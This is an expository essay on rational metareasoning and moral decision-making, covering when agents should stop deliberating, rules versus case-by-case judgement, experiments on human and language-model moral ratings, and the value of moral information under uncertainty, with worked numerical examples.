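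One way to represent an agent in this position is with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function gives the arguments weights that the evidence doesn't rule out. The value of further thought is then a range rather than a single number.

Suppose nets lead another charity by 10 units on direct benefits, and the expected population effect is between −40 and +40 units, depending on the function. A demographic study could change the estimated lead, with a spread of 20 units.

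| Expected population effect | Lead of nets | Gain from the study |
|---|---|---|
| +40 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.96 |
| −10 | 0 | 7.98 |
| −40 | −30 | 0.59 |

If the study costs 10 units, it is not worth doing under any function in the set, so the agent can stop without settling the argument about population. If it costs 0.01, it is worth doing under every function. At any cost between 0.04 and 7.98, it is worth doing under some functions but not others. The calculation also favours the study by assuming that the agent will afterwards act on whichever function was used to value it. An agent that still had the whole set might be just as undecided after the study.

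Greaves considers three rules for choosing with a set of probability functions. They apply equally to the choice between thinking and acting, but none of them determines when the agent should stop thinking. A liberal rule permits an option unless every function ranks the same alternative above it, so the agent may either stop or continue and has to pick arbitrarily. A restrictive rule forbids an option if any function ranks an alternative above it, so the agent may neither stop nor continue. On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

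She also takes seriously the sceptical answer that a rational agent settles on one set of probabilities, which would make the value of thought a single number again. But someone else could settle on different probabilities from the same evidence, and would then stop deliberating at a different point. Thorstad and Mogensen object that such an agent's choices depend on differences it can't perceive, such as whether getting up early has a $10^{-16}$ or a $10^{-14}$ chance of preventing a catastrophe.

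They also object to gathering evidence because commissioning a study is itself an action with distant effects, so an agent that is clueless about its other actions is clueless about that one too. For the stopping rule, this means that the downside of a step may be as uncertain as its benefit. A month spent on the study delays the nets, but nobody can tell whether the delay does harm without knowing whether the nets are good in the long run.

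### Heuristics for clueless agents

Thorstad and Mogensen propose asking how an agent should decide, which they call a question of procedural rationality, instead of what it should do, which they call a question of substantive rationality. They think we often know the answer to the first question without knowing the answer to the second. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of the long-term effects. Someone with five hundred dollars should leave the decision to a better-equipped organisation or, failing that, use a sparse model. Someone wondering whether to get out of bed should decide quickly based on the short-term effects, without gathering evidence.

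They justify such simple procedures, or heuristics, partly by the trade-off between accuracy and effort, which is the familiar comparison of gain and cost. Their other justification is that using less information can produce better predictions. A forecaster's average squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance is how much forecasts would change if they were based on different data. A model of how long cars last gets worse if it includes the driver's weight, because the extra variable barely reduces bias and gives the model more chances to fit accidental patterns. Models of the distant future need many variables and assumptions, and nobody has observed the outcomes that would correct them.

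Suppose distant effects typically change the lead by 6 units, and an attempt to estimate them has a typical error of 10. Ignoring them adds 36 to the squared error, while including the estimate at full weight adds 100, so ignoring them is better even if the estimate takes no time to make. An agent that knew both figures could do better still by giving the estimate about a quarter of its weight, which adds about 26. But if distant effects typically change the lead by 1,000 units, ignoring them adds a million. The case for ignoring distant effects therefore depends on how large they are compared with the errors in estimating them, and their size was the original question.

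Evaluating heuristics also requires a standard that rational metareasoning doesn't contain. Metareasoning evaluates a way of deciding by the expected consequences of using it. If that is the only standard, an agent that can't assess the consequences of its actions can't assess its ways of deciding either. Thorstad and Mogensen recognize this difficulty and deny that procedural rationality reduces to choosing whichever procedure it would be rational to adopt. They use the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man threatened by a robber who wants him to open his safe. If the man could make himself temporarily irrational, the threats would stop working, so it would be rational for him to adopt an irrational way of deciding.

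The example shows that the two can differ, but it doesn't supply the separate standard. Thorstad and Mogensen still need a measure of a decision's quality to balance against the effort it takes. The agent is clueless about any measure that includes distant effects, and leaving them out needs a justification. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* raises the similar question of why a strategy that succeeds at a local scale should also succeed over the long term. For example, an ambulance service can test a quick rule against last year's calls, but those records only show what happened within the year.

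## Can rules worked out in advance replace deliberation on the spot?

An ambulance service can test a quick rule against last year's calls before the next emergency. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to critics of consequentialist reasoning who said that nobody has time to weigh an action's effects on everyone's happiness before acting. He pointed out that sailors don't work out the positions of the stars at sea. They take the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables in which astronomers have already calculated those positions for the coming year. Mill thought that people likewise go through life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

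Working out a rule in advance, like choosing a bounded-optimal program, moves the effort to a time when delay harms nobody and spreads it over many decisions. Suppose a dispatcher loses 2 units of good by deliberating for four minutes. If her service instead spends 500 hours developing a rule and uses it for 30,000 calls, the work comes to one minute per call, and no patient waits while it is done.

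### An almanac without astronomers

Dennett thinks Mill's comparison of ethics to navigation misleads in three ways. No moral theory is as widely accepted as astronomy. Nobody has a workable procedure for calculating moral answers like the one navigators use to find their position. And people have never derived their everyday moral rules from a theory; they have only guessed that a theory would support them.

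Dennett imagines a weather bureau with a proven forecasting method that needs a month on a bank of supercomputers to predict tomorrow's weather. The forecasters never use it, and instead look at the maps, apply their favourite sayings about red skies and aching joints, and vote. He thinks everyday morality has the same standing as the *Old Farmer's Almanac*, a collection of sayings and traditions that even experts rely on, though nobody has shown that it is correct.

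The forecasters in his story have a pretty good record, though, which is a reason to trust a rule that nobody has derived. An ambulance service can compile such a record, but a government can't do so for a rule about dams. Records also don't show which outcomes are good.

### Two levels of moral thinking

The philosopher R. M. Hare developed the idea further in *Moral Thinking* (1981), and Agrawal and Danks take up his account in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*. Hare distinguished a critical level of thinking, at which people choose their moral principles, from an intuitive level, at which they apply those principles to particular cases. An archangel with unlimited powers of thought would use only the critical level, while a "prole" incapable of critical thought would rely entirely on intuition. Human beings need some mixture of the two, and Hare left it to psychology to determine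 the exact mixture.

We could try to avoid deliberating on the spot by adding exceptions to our principles until they covered every case. Hare saw that a few hard cases would soon make the principles very long, and gave an example that runs to 43 words. A principle that depended on ten yes-or-no features would have to cover 1,024 kinds of case, and one that depended on twenty, over a million. Short principles are easier to use but sometimes give the wrong answer, so people need to know when to stop applying them and think.

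### Choosing among 250,000 applicants

Dennett examines how people decide when they can't consider everything. In his example, a philosophy department must award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country, and 250,000 students apply. At half an hour per dossier, one person would need more than sixty years of full-time work to read them all.

Dennett's colleagues tend to suggest similar solutions. The department first screens applicants by a few crude, easily checked criteria, such as grades. It then draws 50 or 100 of the remaining applicants by lottery, and a committee reads their dossiers. The department will almost certainly miss the best candidate, and some of the losers could probably prove they were better than the winner, but it may still have done as well as it could.

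Dennett finds the same pattern on smaller scales. At the meeting to choose the procedure, the chair ignores several members who may have good ideas. A member who isn't called on wonders whether to insist on speaking, and drops that question too without thinking it through. Dennett concludes that people satisfice at every level, including when they choose how to make a decision.

In Dennett's story, some members think after the vote that the committee could have read 200 dossiers, or only 20. They soon let the matter go, but they could have calculated how much they would gain by reading more. If the committee can recognise the best dossier it reads, the best of $n$ dossiers drawn at random is, on average, better than a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the pool.

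| Dossiers read | Hours | Share of the pool that the best one beats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 95.2% |
| 100 | 50 | 99.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 99.5% |

Going from 20 to 100 dossiers takes 40 hours and gains 3.8 percentage points. The next 100 take 50 hours and gain half a point. The department still has to judge what half a point is worth, but it can do so before the next competition and write the number of dossiers into its rules.

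### Ending an argument

A group also needs some way to end its discussions, but thoughtful members will ask what justifies any rule for doing so. Dennett therefore looks for "conversation-stoppers", remarks that appeal to people's reason while discouraging them from reasoning further, such as "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise". These remarks can't withstand prolonged questioning, but they usually hold up long enough for people to act. Dennett thinks a person deliberating alone needs them too.

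He thinks it is a mistake to demand a justification for every rule, because people would never finish, and also a mistake to put a rule beyond all question, because people could then never correct it. He expects the balance between questioning rules and accepting them to keep shifting. He defends rules only on the ground that people get by somewhat with them and not at all without them.

Dennett also borrows a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which stopping deliberation has a benefit besides saving time. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button and ten minutes to think. Anyone who presses gets \$100. Those who refrain get \$1,000 each if nobody presses, and nothing if anyone does. Suppose each of the other 19 independently refrains with probability $p$. Refraining is then worth $1000\,p^{19}$ dollars on average. That is \$826 if $p$ is 0.99, but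 only \$88 if $p$ is 0.88, which is less than the \$100 for pressing. Anyone who starts to wonder whether the others are having doubts has a reason to lower their estimate of $p$.

Ignoring the time it takes, an agent acting alone can't expect to choose worse by thinking more, but a group can if its members know the others are still thinking. If all twenty followed a rule without reconsidering it, each would earn \$1,000. Promises work similarly, since they are much less useful if people expect each other to recalculate.

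In *For and Against Moral Conversation-Stoppers* (2018), Piper agrees that these remarks help in practice but argues that habitually being suspicious of them has moral and philosophical benefits. People can do both by relying on the remarks at one time and questioning them at another. For example, a dispatcher can follow a rule during the night and question it at the monthly review. But if the rule is wrong for a patient that night, the review comes too late to help, so the dispatcher also needs a test for when to question the rule immediately.

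### When to reconsider a maxim

Agrawal and Danks propose such a test. They call a principle a maxim if it leads to the right action in many situations but the agent may override it in some. They assume, without endorsing the view, that the right action is the one with the best consequences, and ask how an agent with limited time should try to find it.

The agent has to decide whether to consider overriding the maxim at all. If she does consider it, she analyses the case and then decides whether to override. In their model, following the maxim is worth 0. Before any analysis, overriding it is equally likely to be worth $2x$ or $-2x$, and an analysis that takes time $t$ would reveal which. She would override only if the analysis came out in favour, so its value before costs is

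$$VOC = \tfrac12 \times 2x + \tfrac12 \times 0 = x.$$

She should analyse the case if $x$ is greater than the cost of spending time $t$, and otherwise follow the maxim at once.

Suppose the analysis takes the dispatcher four minutes, a loss of 2 units. If overriding the maxim would gain or lose 1 unit, then $x$ is 0.5 and she should follow the maxim. If it would gain or lose 40 units, $x$ is 20 and she should analyse the case, though half the time she will then follow the maxim anyway.

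Good maxims are right far more than half the time. If overriding has only a 5% chance of gaining $G$ units and otherwise does harm, the analysis is worth $0.05\,G$, so it is worth doing only if $G$ is above 40. The formula needs a correction if overriding already looks better than following the maxim. With a 60% chance of gaining $2x$ and a 40% chance of losing $2x$, the agent would gain $0.4x$ on average by overriding without any analysis, so the analysis adds $0.8x$ rather than the $1.2x$ the formula gives.

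In one of Agrawal and Danks's examples, a friend asks where their weapon is. The agent's maxim is to tell the truth, and in an ordinary case it is a close call whether to think about lying. If the friend has become ill and seems likely to hurt someone, the agent should consider lying, because a few moments' thought could prevent a serious injury.

### Rule worship and collapse

The model is meant to avoid two objections to rule consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if it follows from rules that would do the most good if everyone adopted them. One objection is that the theory amounts to rule worship, because it tells people to follow a rule even when they know breaking it would do more good. The other is that the theory collapses, because rules precise enough to avoid such cases would need so many exceptions that following them would be the same as judging each case separately.

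Agrawal and Danks answer the charge of rule worship by letting the agent break a maxim when analysis is worth the effort and supports breaking it. They answer the charge of collapse by letting her keep simple maxims, since she can analyse a case more deeply when much is at stake. Chess players similarly try to control the centre of the board, but an experienced player gives it up on seeing a way to force checkmate in three moves.

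Avoiding rule worship has a drawback, as an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross shows. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought we should keep the promise unless breaking it would do much more good. An agent who follows maxims would also keep it if finding the extra unit took any effort. But in Ross's example she already knows the figures, so she has no effort to save and should break the promise. The model supports keeping promises only when the agent doesn't know that breaking them would be slightly better.

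### Deciding from a few imagined outcomes

Agrawal and Danks also draw on work by the psychologist Edward Vul and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that people may judge chances by imagining a few outcomes rather than calculating probabilities. Suppose one answer is right with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Someone who always picks the likelier answer is right 90% of the time. Someone who acts on a single imagined outcome, drawn with those probabilities, is right 82% of the time. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority raises this to 87.8%.

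Suppose being right is worth 10 units and the effort of imagining each outcome counts as a loss of 0.5 units. Imagining three outcomes instead of one then gains 0.58 units but takes 1 unit of extra effort, so one outcome is enough. If being right is worth 100 units, the gain is 5.8 units and the extra effort is worthwhile. A second outcome without a third adds nothing, because it can only confirm the first or produce a tie. An agent that considers the value of only one more outcome at a time would therefore stop after the first, however much was at stake.

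Imagining only a few outcomes is dangerous when a rare outcome is disastrous. In Agrawal and Danks's version of Russian roulette, the player has a five-in-six chance of a thrill worth 1 unit and a one-in-six chance of death, which counts as a loss of a billion units. A player who refuses only if one of the imagined outcomes is death will refuse 84% of the time after imagining ten outcomes, and must imagine 51 to refuse 99.99% of the time.

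The psychologist Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed that people should imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. In the formula that Agrawal and Danks give, the agent imagines each outcome in proportion to its probability times the distance of its value from the gamble's average. Agrawal and Danks report that the player then refuses 99.99% of the time after imagining a single outcome, but the formula doesn't give that result. When a gamble has only two outcomes, the two products are always equal, so the player imagines the death half the time and needs to imagine 14 outcomes to refuse that often. If the distance were measured from zero instead, one outcome would be enough.

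With either formula, the player must already know that one of the outcomes is disastrous. A maxim against the game stores that knowledge, so people who follow it don't have to imagine the outcomes. They will also condemn the occasional harmless case. Agrawal and Danks use this to explain why people condemn taboo acts even in stories written to remove the harm. On their account, checking for harm would gain people too little to be worth the effort.

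### Do people think harder when more is at stake?

If people weigh effort against stakes, they should drop simple rules when the stakes rise. Wu, Ren and Levine (2023) tested this in *Resource-rational moral judgment* with a story about a doctor and a line of patients. Treating patients in order of arrival takes less thought than comparing their conditions. The researchers varied the number of patients and the severity of their symptoms, from a runny nose to seizures. People favoured comparing conditions more often when the symptoms were severe and when the line was short.

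In a 2024 paper with the same title, Wu, Ren and colleagues kept the line at ten patients and varied only how sick the patients were. The first patient was never the sickest, and the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest stayed the same. The researchers asked 100 people, half in each condition, to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to treat the first patient first, and how acceptable it would be to treat someone else first. They also asked each of three language models the same questions 50 times.

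| | Treat the first in line: mild → severe | Treat someone else: mild → severe |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 |
| Mixtral | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 |

Another 100 people read about Hank, whom a stranger offers money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. When the offer rose from \$50,000 to \$5 million, the average rating for accepting it rose from 4.4 to 5.3. With the larger sum, a distinct group thought he should give half of it to the neighbours, which suggests they had imagined what the neighbours would agree to.

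These ratings don't measure effort. Someone might weigh the rule against the harm in one quick judgement and still give the harm more weight when the patients were sicker. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they infer how people decided from their verdicts, and suggest testing people under time limits. The 2023 result about the length of the line is better evidence, because more patients make the comparison harder without making anyone sicker. But a longer line can also mean the doctor passes over more people, which some may find unfair.

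A later test, reported in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, found that a third of participants consistently followed the strict rule and another third consistently imagined what the people affected would agree to. At most about a third can therefore have changed their method with the stakes, and an average rating doesn't show this. Kardos argues in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use.

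### Rules as stored agreements

The theory behind these experiments doesn't treat rules as approximations to the best consequences. It belongs to contractualism, on which the right action depends on what the people affected would agree to. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should approximate such agreements with whatever method suits the case. A system could bring people together to negotiate, simulate the negotiation, or apply a rule that stores the result of an earlier one. It would choose the method $m$ that maximises

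$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big],$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement the method arrives at, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with not cooperating, and $C$ is the cost of using the method.

Suppose a rule gives two neighbours gains of 4 each, with a penalty of 1 for computing time, while a simulated negotiation gives them gains of 6 and 5, with a penalty of 20. Multiplying the gains and subtracting the penalty gives $16 - 1 = 15$ for the rule and $30 - 20 = 10$ for the negotiation, so the system should use the rule. If we measure one neighbour's gains in units a tenth as large, the products become 160 and 300, and the system should negotiate, although the situation hasn't changed. Changing the units doesn't affect which product is larger, but it can affect which score is higher after the penalties are subtracted. Levine and colleagues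 offer the formula as only one way to state the problem. Anyone who uses it must first decide how to measure people's gains against computing time.

### Do language models set rules aside when they think longer?

In the triage experiments, GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction as people's, but when asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always chose the first person in line. GPT-3.5 gave a usable rating in at most a third of the queries. Mixtral's ratings hardly changed with the stakes, and it always chose to break the rule.

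Later studies of newer models don't suggest that more reasoning generally shifts them from following rules to weighing consequences. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) asked 13 models whether someone had broken a rule in cases where its wording and its purpose gave different answers. For example, a blind man brings a well-trained guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs to stop them disturbing customers. Telling the models to hurry had mixed effects. Raising the reasoning effort made no detectable difference for most models with that setting, though GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to the rule's purpose at higher settings.

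*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that in healthcare decisions, models commit more strongly to fair procedure when they use extended thinking. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) covers trolley dilemmas, in which the model must choose which people to save. The models' reasoning appealed to rules more often than to consequences. More capable models appealed more to consequences when the groups differed in size and more to rules when the groups were equal. This resembles what Agrawal and Danks recommend, since counting lives can't decide between groups of equal size.

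### A firefighting robot with little time

An agent could also use both rules and calculations, and trust the calculations less when it has little time. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. FROBO can save only one of two rooms. One holds insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts, and the other holds an unconscious patient. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin because FROBO has hastily predicted that the blockade will continue, but a rule to fight fires wherever someone is in immediate danger favours the patient.

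FROBO gives utilitarianism a weight of 0.6 and the rule-based theory 0.4, to reflect how many people support each. Szabo and Modgil then score how well each theory's evaluation of each room holds up under tight limits. The utilitarian evaluation of the left room scores 0.1 because it depends on the forecast, and the other evaluations score 1. Multiplying the weights by these scores gives 0.06 and 0.4 for the left room, which become 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to add up to 1. The weights for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

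This shift doesn't change the choice in their first example. The left room is worth 1 and the right 0 under utilitarianism, and they are worth 0 and 3 under the rule-based theory. With the original weights, the left room gets 0.6 and the right 1.2, so FROBO would save the patient anyway.

The shift does change the choice in their second example. They replace the rule-based theory with a two-level one, which has a rule for saving the patient but must calculate the value of the insulin. They also suppose that tight limits make every calculation unreliable, scoring 0.1, while the rule still scores 1.

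| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level value | 4 | 3 |
| Total with the original weights | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Total after the shift | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the insulin, yet FROBO saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. They defend it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, women had higher admission rates than men in a university's individual departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

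This defence isn't convincing for FROBO. The value of saving the patient more than doubles even though FROBO has learned nothing new about the patient. It rises because weight shifts from the utilitarian value of 0 to a value of 3 from a theory that may use a different scale. An agent that distrusts its forecast could instead move the forecast toward what it would have guessed without any analysis, and leave the weights alone.

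The choice also depends on the score of 0.1 for FROBO's calculations. FROBO saves the patient if this score is below about 0.24, and the insulin if it is higher. Szabo and Modgil assign the score themselves and don't claim that agents ought to adjust their weights with these formulas. In their story, a longer analysis would have predicted that the blockade would soon end, so the rule leads to the better choice. If the blockade had lasted, the same rule might have led to many more deaths than it prevented. FROBO can't find out during the fire whether the blockade will last, but its designers could check how often its hasty forecasts turn out wrong.

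Szabo and Modgil also think that an agent should trust its rules less in new situations. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park shouldn't keep out an ambulance if the people who wrote the ban didn't think of ambulances. FROBO has a reason to rely on the rule because its situation is urgent, but also a reason to doubt the rule because the situation is new.

### Deciding when to override a rule

An agent that may override its rules has to recognise when to do so. In Agrawal and Danks's model, it needs to know how likely the maxim is to be wrong and how much is at stake, and working these out takes thought. They accept that an exact calculation would start a regress, and suppose that people approximate it with quick habits. They leave open whether those habits are learned or evolved. Even judging whether someone may cut into a queue can be hard to analyse. People often ask what would happen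 if everyone felt free to do so, and *How do People Universalize?* describes a full answer as extremely complex, because each person in the imagined crowd plans while anticipating the others' moves.

The agent can avoid most of this work by using a warning sign that is quick to check. Suppose a dispatcher's rule is wrong in 2% of calls and loses 40 units each time. Four minutes of deliberation always reveals the mistake but loses 2 units. A short checklist loses only 0.05 units, and it flags 90% of the calls where the rule is wrong and 5% of the others. She deliberates only about the flagged calls, which are 6.7% of the total.

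| Policy | Cost of checking and deliberating | Loss from mistakes | Total per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always deliberate | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Deliberate when the checklist flags a call | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The checklist is the best of the three policies as long as a mistake loses between about 10 and 900 units. Two services that put the loss at 15 and 600 units would use the same procedure, although one figure is forty times the other. They can use their records to estimate how often the rule is wrong and how often the checklist catches the error. This policy is a less arbitrary stopping point than most of the calculations so far, because people who disagree widely about values would still choose it.

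Following a rule except in flagged cases works less well when a tiny chance of an enormous loss is enough to flag a case. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units is an expected loss of 1,000 units, far more than the dispatcher would lose by deliberating for four minutes, so she would have to reconsider her rule on almost every call. Under Agrawal and Danks's model she should do this, because the model assumes that analysis always reveals the answer. If no analysis could reveal it, deliberating would be useless and she should follow the rule. A caller who knows how she decides could also exaggerate the danger to make her set the rule aside. Dennett's conversation-stoppers are harder to exploit because they don't depend on an estimate of what is at stake.

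A checklist also covers only the kinds of exception that its writers thought of, and they had to decide how far ahead to look when they wrote it. The reservoir's staff would have months to write a rule for releasing water, while the operator has only minutes, but the staff would still have to decide how many storms to include.

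## Does the calculation assume the moral answer it is meant to find?

The staff who write the reservoir's rule would also have to decide which losses to count. A release can drown farm animals as well as flood homes, and the staff might forecast both exactly and still not know how much a drowned pig matters. They could think about that question for an hour or a year, but every method described so far measures the benefit of thinking with a utility function that already includes how much a pig matters.

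### A system unsure how much pigs matter

Suppose a computer system controls the reservoir and must open one of two channels. The east channel would flood 30 empty homes. The west channel would flood 10 empty homes and drown 1,000 pigs. The system is sure of these facts but unsure which of two moral theories is right. On the first, drowning a pig is as bad as flooding a thousandth of a home. On the second, it is fifty times as bad, equivalent to flooding a twentieth of a home. The system's credence (degree of confidence) is 80% in the first theory and 20% in the second.

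| | Credence | East channel | West channel | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 80% | −30 | −11 | west, by 19 |
| Second theory | 20% | −30 | −60 | east, by 30 |
| Average | | −30 | −20.8 | west, by 9.2 |

The system could open the west channel now or first spend an hour thinking about which theory is right. The water rises during that hour, which loses half a home on average. If the system values the hour by the first theory, the west channel is already the right choice, so the only change thinking could make is a switch to the east channel, which would lose 19. If it values the hour by the second theory, it already prefers the east channel, and a switch would lose 30. Averaging the theories into one fixed weight of 0.0108 homes per pig doesn't help, because the west channel is then better by 9.2, which a switch would lose.

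The circularity objection is that an agent that judges its thinking by a fixed utility function can't expect to gain by questioning that function, because any change to it is a mistake by that function's standard. Whoever chose the function has therefore in effect also decided that the agent shouldn't question it.

### Treating the moral question as an unknown

The main way out is for the system to treat uncertainty about which moral theory is right like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They define an option's "choiceworthiness" on a given theory as the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. They argue that where the theories share a scale, an agent should take the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighting each theory by the agent's credence in it.

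By moral information they mean anything that ought to change someone's confidence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. Its value is

$$\sum_j P(I_j)\,\max_a \sum_i C(T_i \mid I_j)\,CW_i(a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(a),$$

where $I_j$ are the possible results of the inquiry, $C(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ on that theory. The first term is what the agent expects from choosing after it learns the result, and the second is what it expects from choosing now.

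If thinking could reveal the right theory for certain, the system would have an 80% chance of confirming its choice and gaining nothing, and a 20% chance of switching to the east channel and gaining 30 homes. Thinking is therefore worth at most 6 homes, and since each hour of it loses half a home, the system should think for no more than 12 hours on average. The switch no longer counts as a mistake, because the system scores both channels by its revised beliefs, as Russell and Wefald's formula requires.

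The system can now value an hour of thought about pigs without first settling how much they matter. It still needs credences, and how much pigs matter can also affect the cost of thinking. If ten pigs also drown during each hour of thinking, the average loss per hour rises from 0.5 to about 0.61, and the ceiling on thinking time falls to just under 10 hours. The system must also accept the averaging rule. MacAskill and colleagues set aside uncertainty about which theory of rational choice is correct, so an agent that doubts the rule faces the same circularity when it evaluates the rule.

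### How reliable is moral thinking?

Nobody expects an hour or a year of reflection to settle a moral question for certain. MacAskill and colleagues work out what difference this makes for the leader of a charitable foundation with \$10 million to give away. Malaria nets would provide a year of healthy human life for every \$100, or 100,000 years in total. A campaign against cages on egg farms would give 3,800 hens a cage-free life for every \$100. The leader is 99% confident that the improvement in the hens' lives has no value, and has 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. The campaign's expected value is then 38,000 healthy human years, so she prefers the nets.

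But if the campaign matters, it is worth 3.8 million years. Learning the truth would be worth 1% of the 3.7 million years she would gain by switching, or 37,000 years. If her budget is fixed, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it on finding out. The next table shows what happens if she can only consult the philosophical literature, which favours the right answer some of the time.

| Reliability of the literature | Value of consulting it (years of life) | Most she should spend, as a share of her budget |
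|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37,000 | 27% |
| 90% | 23,400 | 19% |
| 75% | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |

(The book gives 23,263 years and 18.5% in the second row, apparently because of rounding.)

At 70%, false alarms would be so common that a favourable verdict would raise her confidence in the hens' importance only to 2.3%. She would need 2.6% to prefer the campaign, so the literature couldn't change her choice, whichever side it favoured.

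MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate how much they might learn by looking at their own record: how many months they have spent on ethical research, how often they changed their minds, and how much each change mattered. They credit the philosopher Christian Tarsney with the objection that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence instead of learning. They reply that self-interest and conformity also keep people from changing their minds when they should, and that anyone who studies moral philosophy meets more arguments than they otherwise would.

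That is a fair defence of studying ethics, but it doesn't help the leader choose between 70% and 90%. A weather forecaster can compare forecasts with the weather, but no later event will show the leader whether hens matter. Her stopping point is a fifth of the budget if she chooses 90% and nothing if she chooses 70%. The calculation is more useful when inquiry is cheap. If reading the literature costs \$10,000, everyone who thinks it is more than about 73% reliable will agree that she should read it.

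### Which value stays the same?

The 12-hour ceiling for the reservoir system assumed that a flooded home is equally bad on both theories. But the theories disagree only about how pigs compare with homes. Pigs might matter fifty times more under the second theory than under the first, or homes might matter fifty times less.

MacAskill and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in the view that all animals are equal. Someone can reach it from ordinary morality by raising the value of animal welfare or by lowering the value of human welfare. They think these are two different theories, that a person may have credence in either, and that how much credence each deserves is a question for moral theory.

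If homes matter fifty times less on the second theory, the gain from switching channels falls from 30 to 0.6. The value of knowing the right theory falls from 6 to 0.12, and the ceiling falls from 12 hours to 18 minutes. A system that splits its 20% credence evenly between the two versions gets a ceiling of just under 7 hours.

The effect is larger still in another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples. Sophie, a student, could become a charity worker and save 100 lives in poor countries, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each. She is 95% sure that helping her family is a hundred times as important as giving strangers the same help, and 5% sure that the two are equally important. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that she should be willing to spend more than 16 of her 40 working years studying ethics if this would settle the question. They assume that helping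 her family is worth the same on both views. If helping strangers is worth the same on both views instead, she should be willing to spend only about three and a half months.

When theories share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues would rescale each theory's scores to have the same variance. For the two channels, this gives the same ceiling, about 8 hours, for both versions of the second theory. But the ceiling now depends on which options the system includes. If it adds the option of keeping both channels closed, which would flood 100 homes and no pigs, the ceiling rises to about 15 hours, even though the system would never choose that option.

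### A theory with enormous stakes

A theory that hardly anyone believes can dominate an average if the stakes are large enough on that theory. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is almost certain that he should, but has a small credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Any such credence makes the average choiceworthiness of lying infinitely bad. A real Doug would also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Not lying would then be infinitely bad on average too, so he couldn't choose between the options by comparing their averages. If he also had some credence in theories on which each option is infinitely right, neither option would have a defined average.

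An extreme moral theory that favors one option affects what the system does more than how long it thinks. Suppose the reservoir system has a one-in-a-million credence that drowning the pigs is as bad as flooding a billion homes. This adds 1,000 homes to the average loss from the west channel, so the system prefers the east channel. Thinking longer could then help only by showing that pigs matter little, and that possibility is worth 15.2 homes, enough to justify 30 hours of thought.

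The calculation can justify very long deliberation when extreme theories favour opposite choices. If the system has the same tiny credence in a theory that favours the west channel just as strongly, the ceiling on deliberation rises to about 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks. Even an argument that was right only 51% of the time about the extreme theory of pigs would justify 31 hours of delay.

MacAskill and colleagues refuse to give such theories zero credence, since no evidence could then ever count in their favour. They mainly reply that enormous stakes cause the same problem when the uncertainty is about facts, as with heavy-tailed outcomes, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. This may be right, but in the meantime it gives the reservoir system no stopping point. Equalising the variances would give one, because a theory's influence would then shrink with its credence,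 and a one-in-a-million theory would have very little. But it would also discard the information that a choice is far more serious under some theories than others.

### Can a duty require someone to find out?

The averaging method doesn't require the theories to be consequentialist. Deontological theories, on which we can have a duty to keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good, could also supply scores. Some of these theories base a person's duties on what that person believes. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that such theories are fatally flawed because they can't properly require people to gather information before acting.

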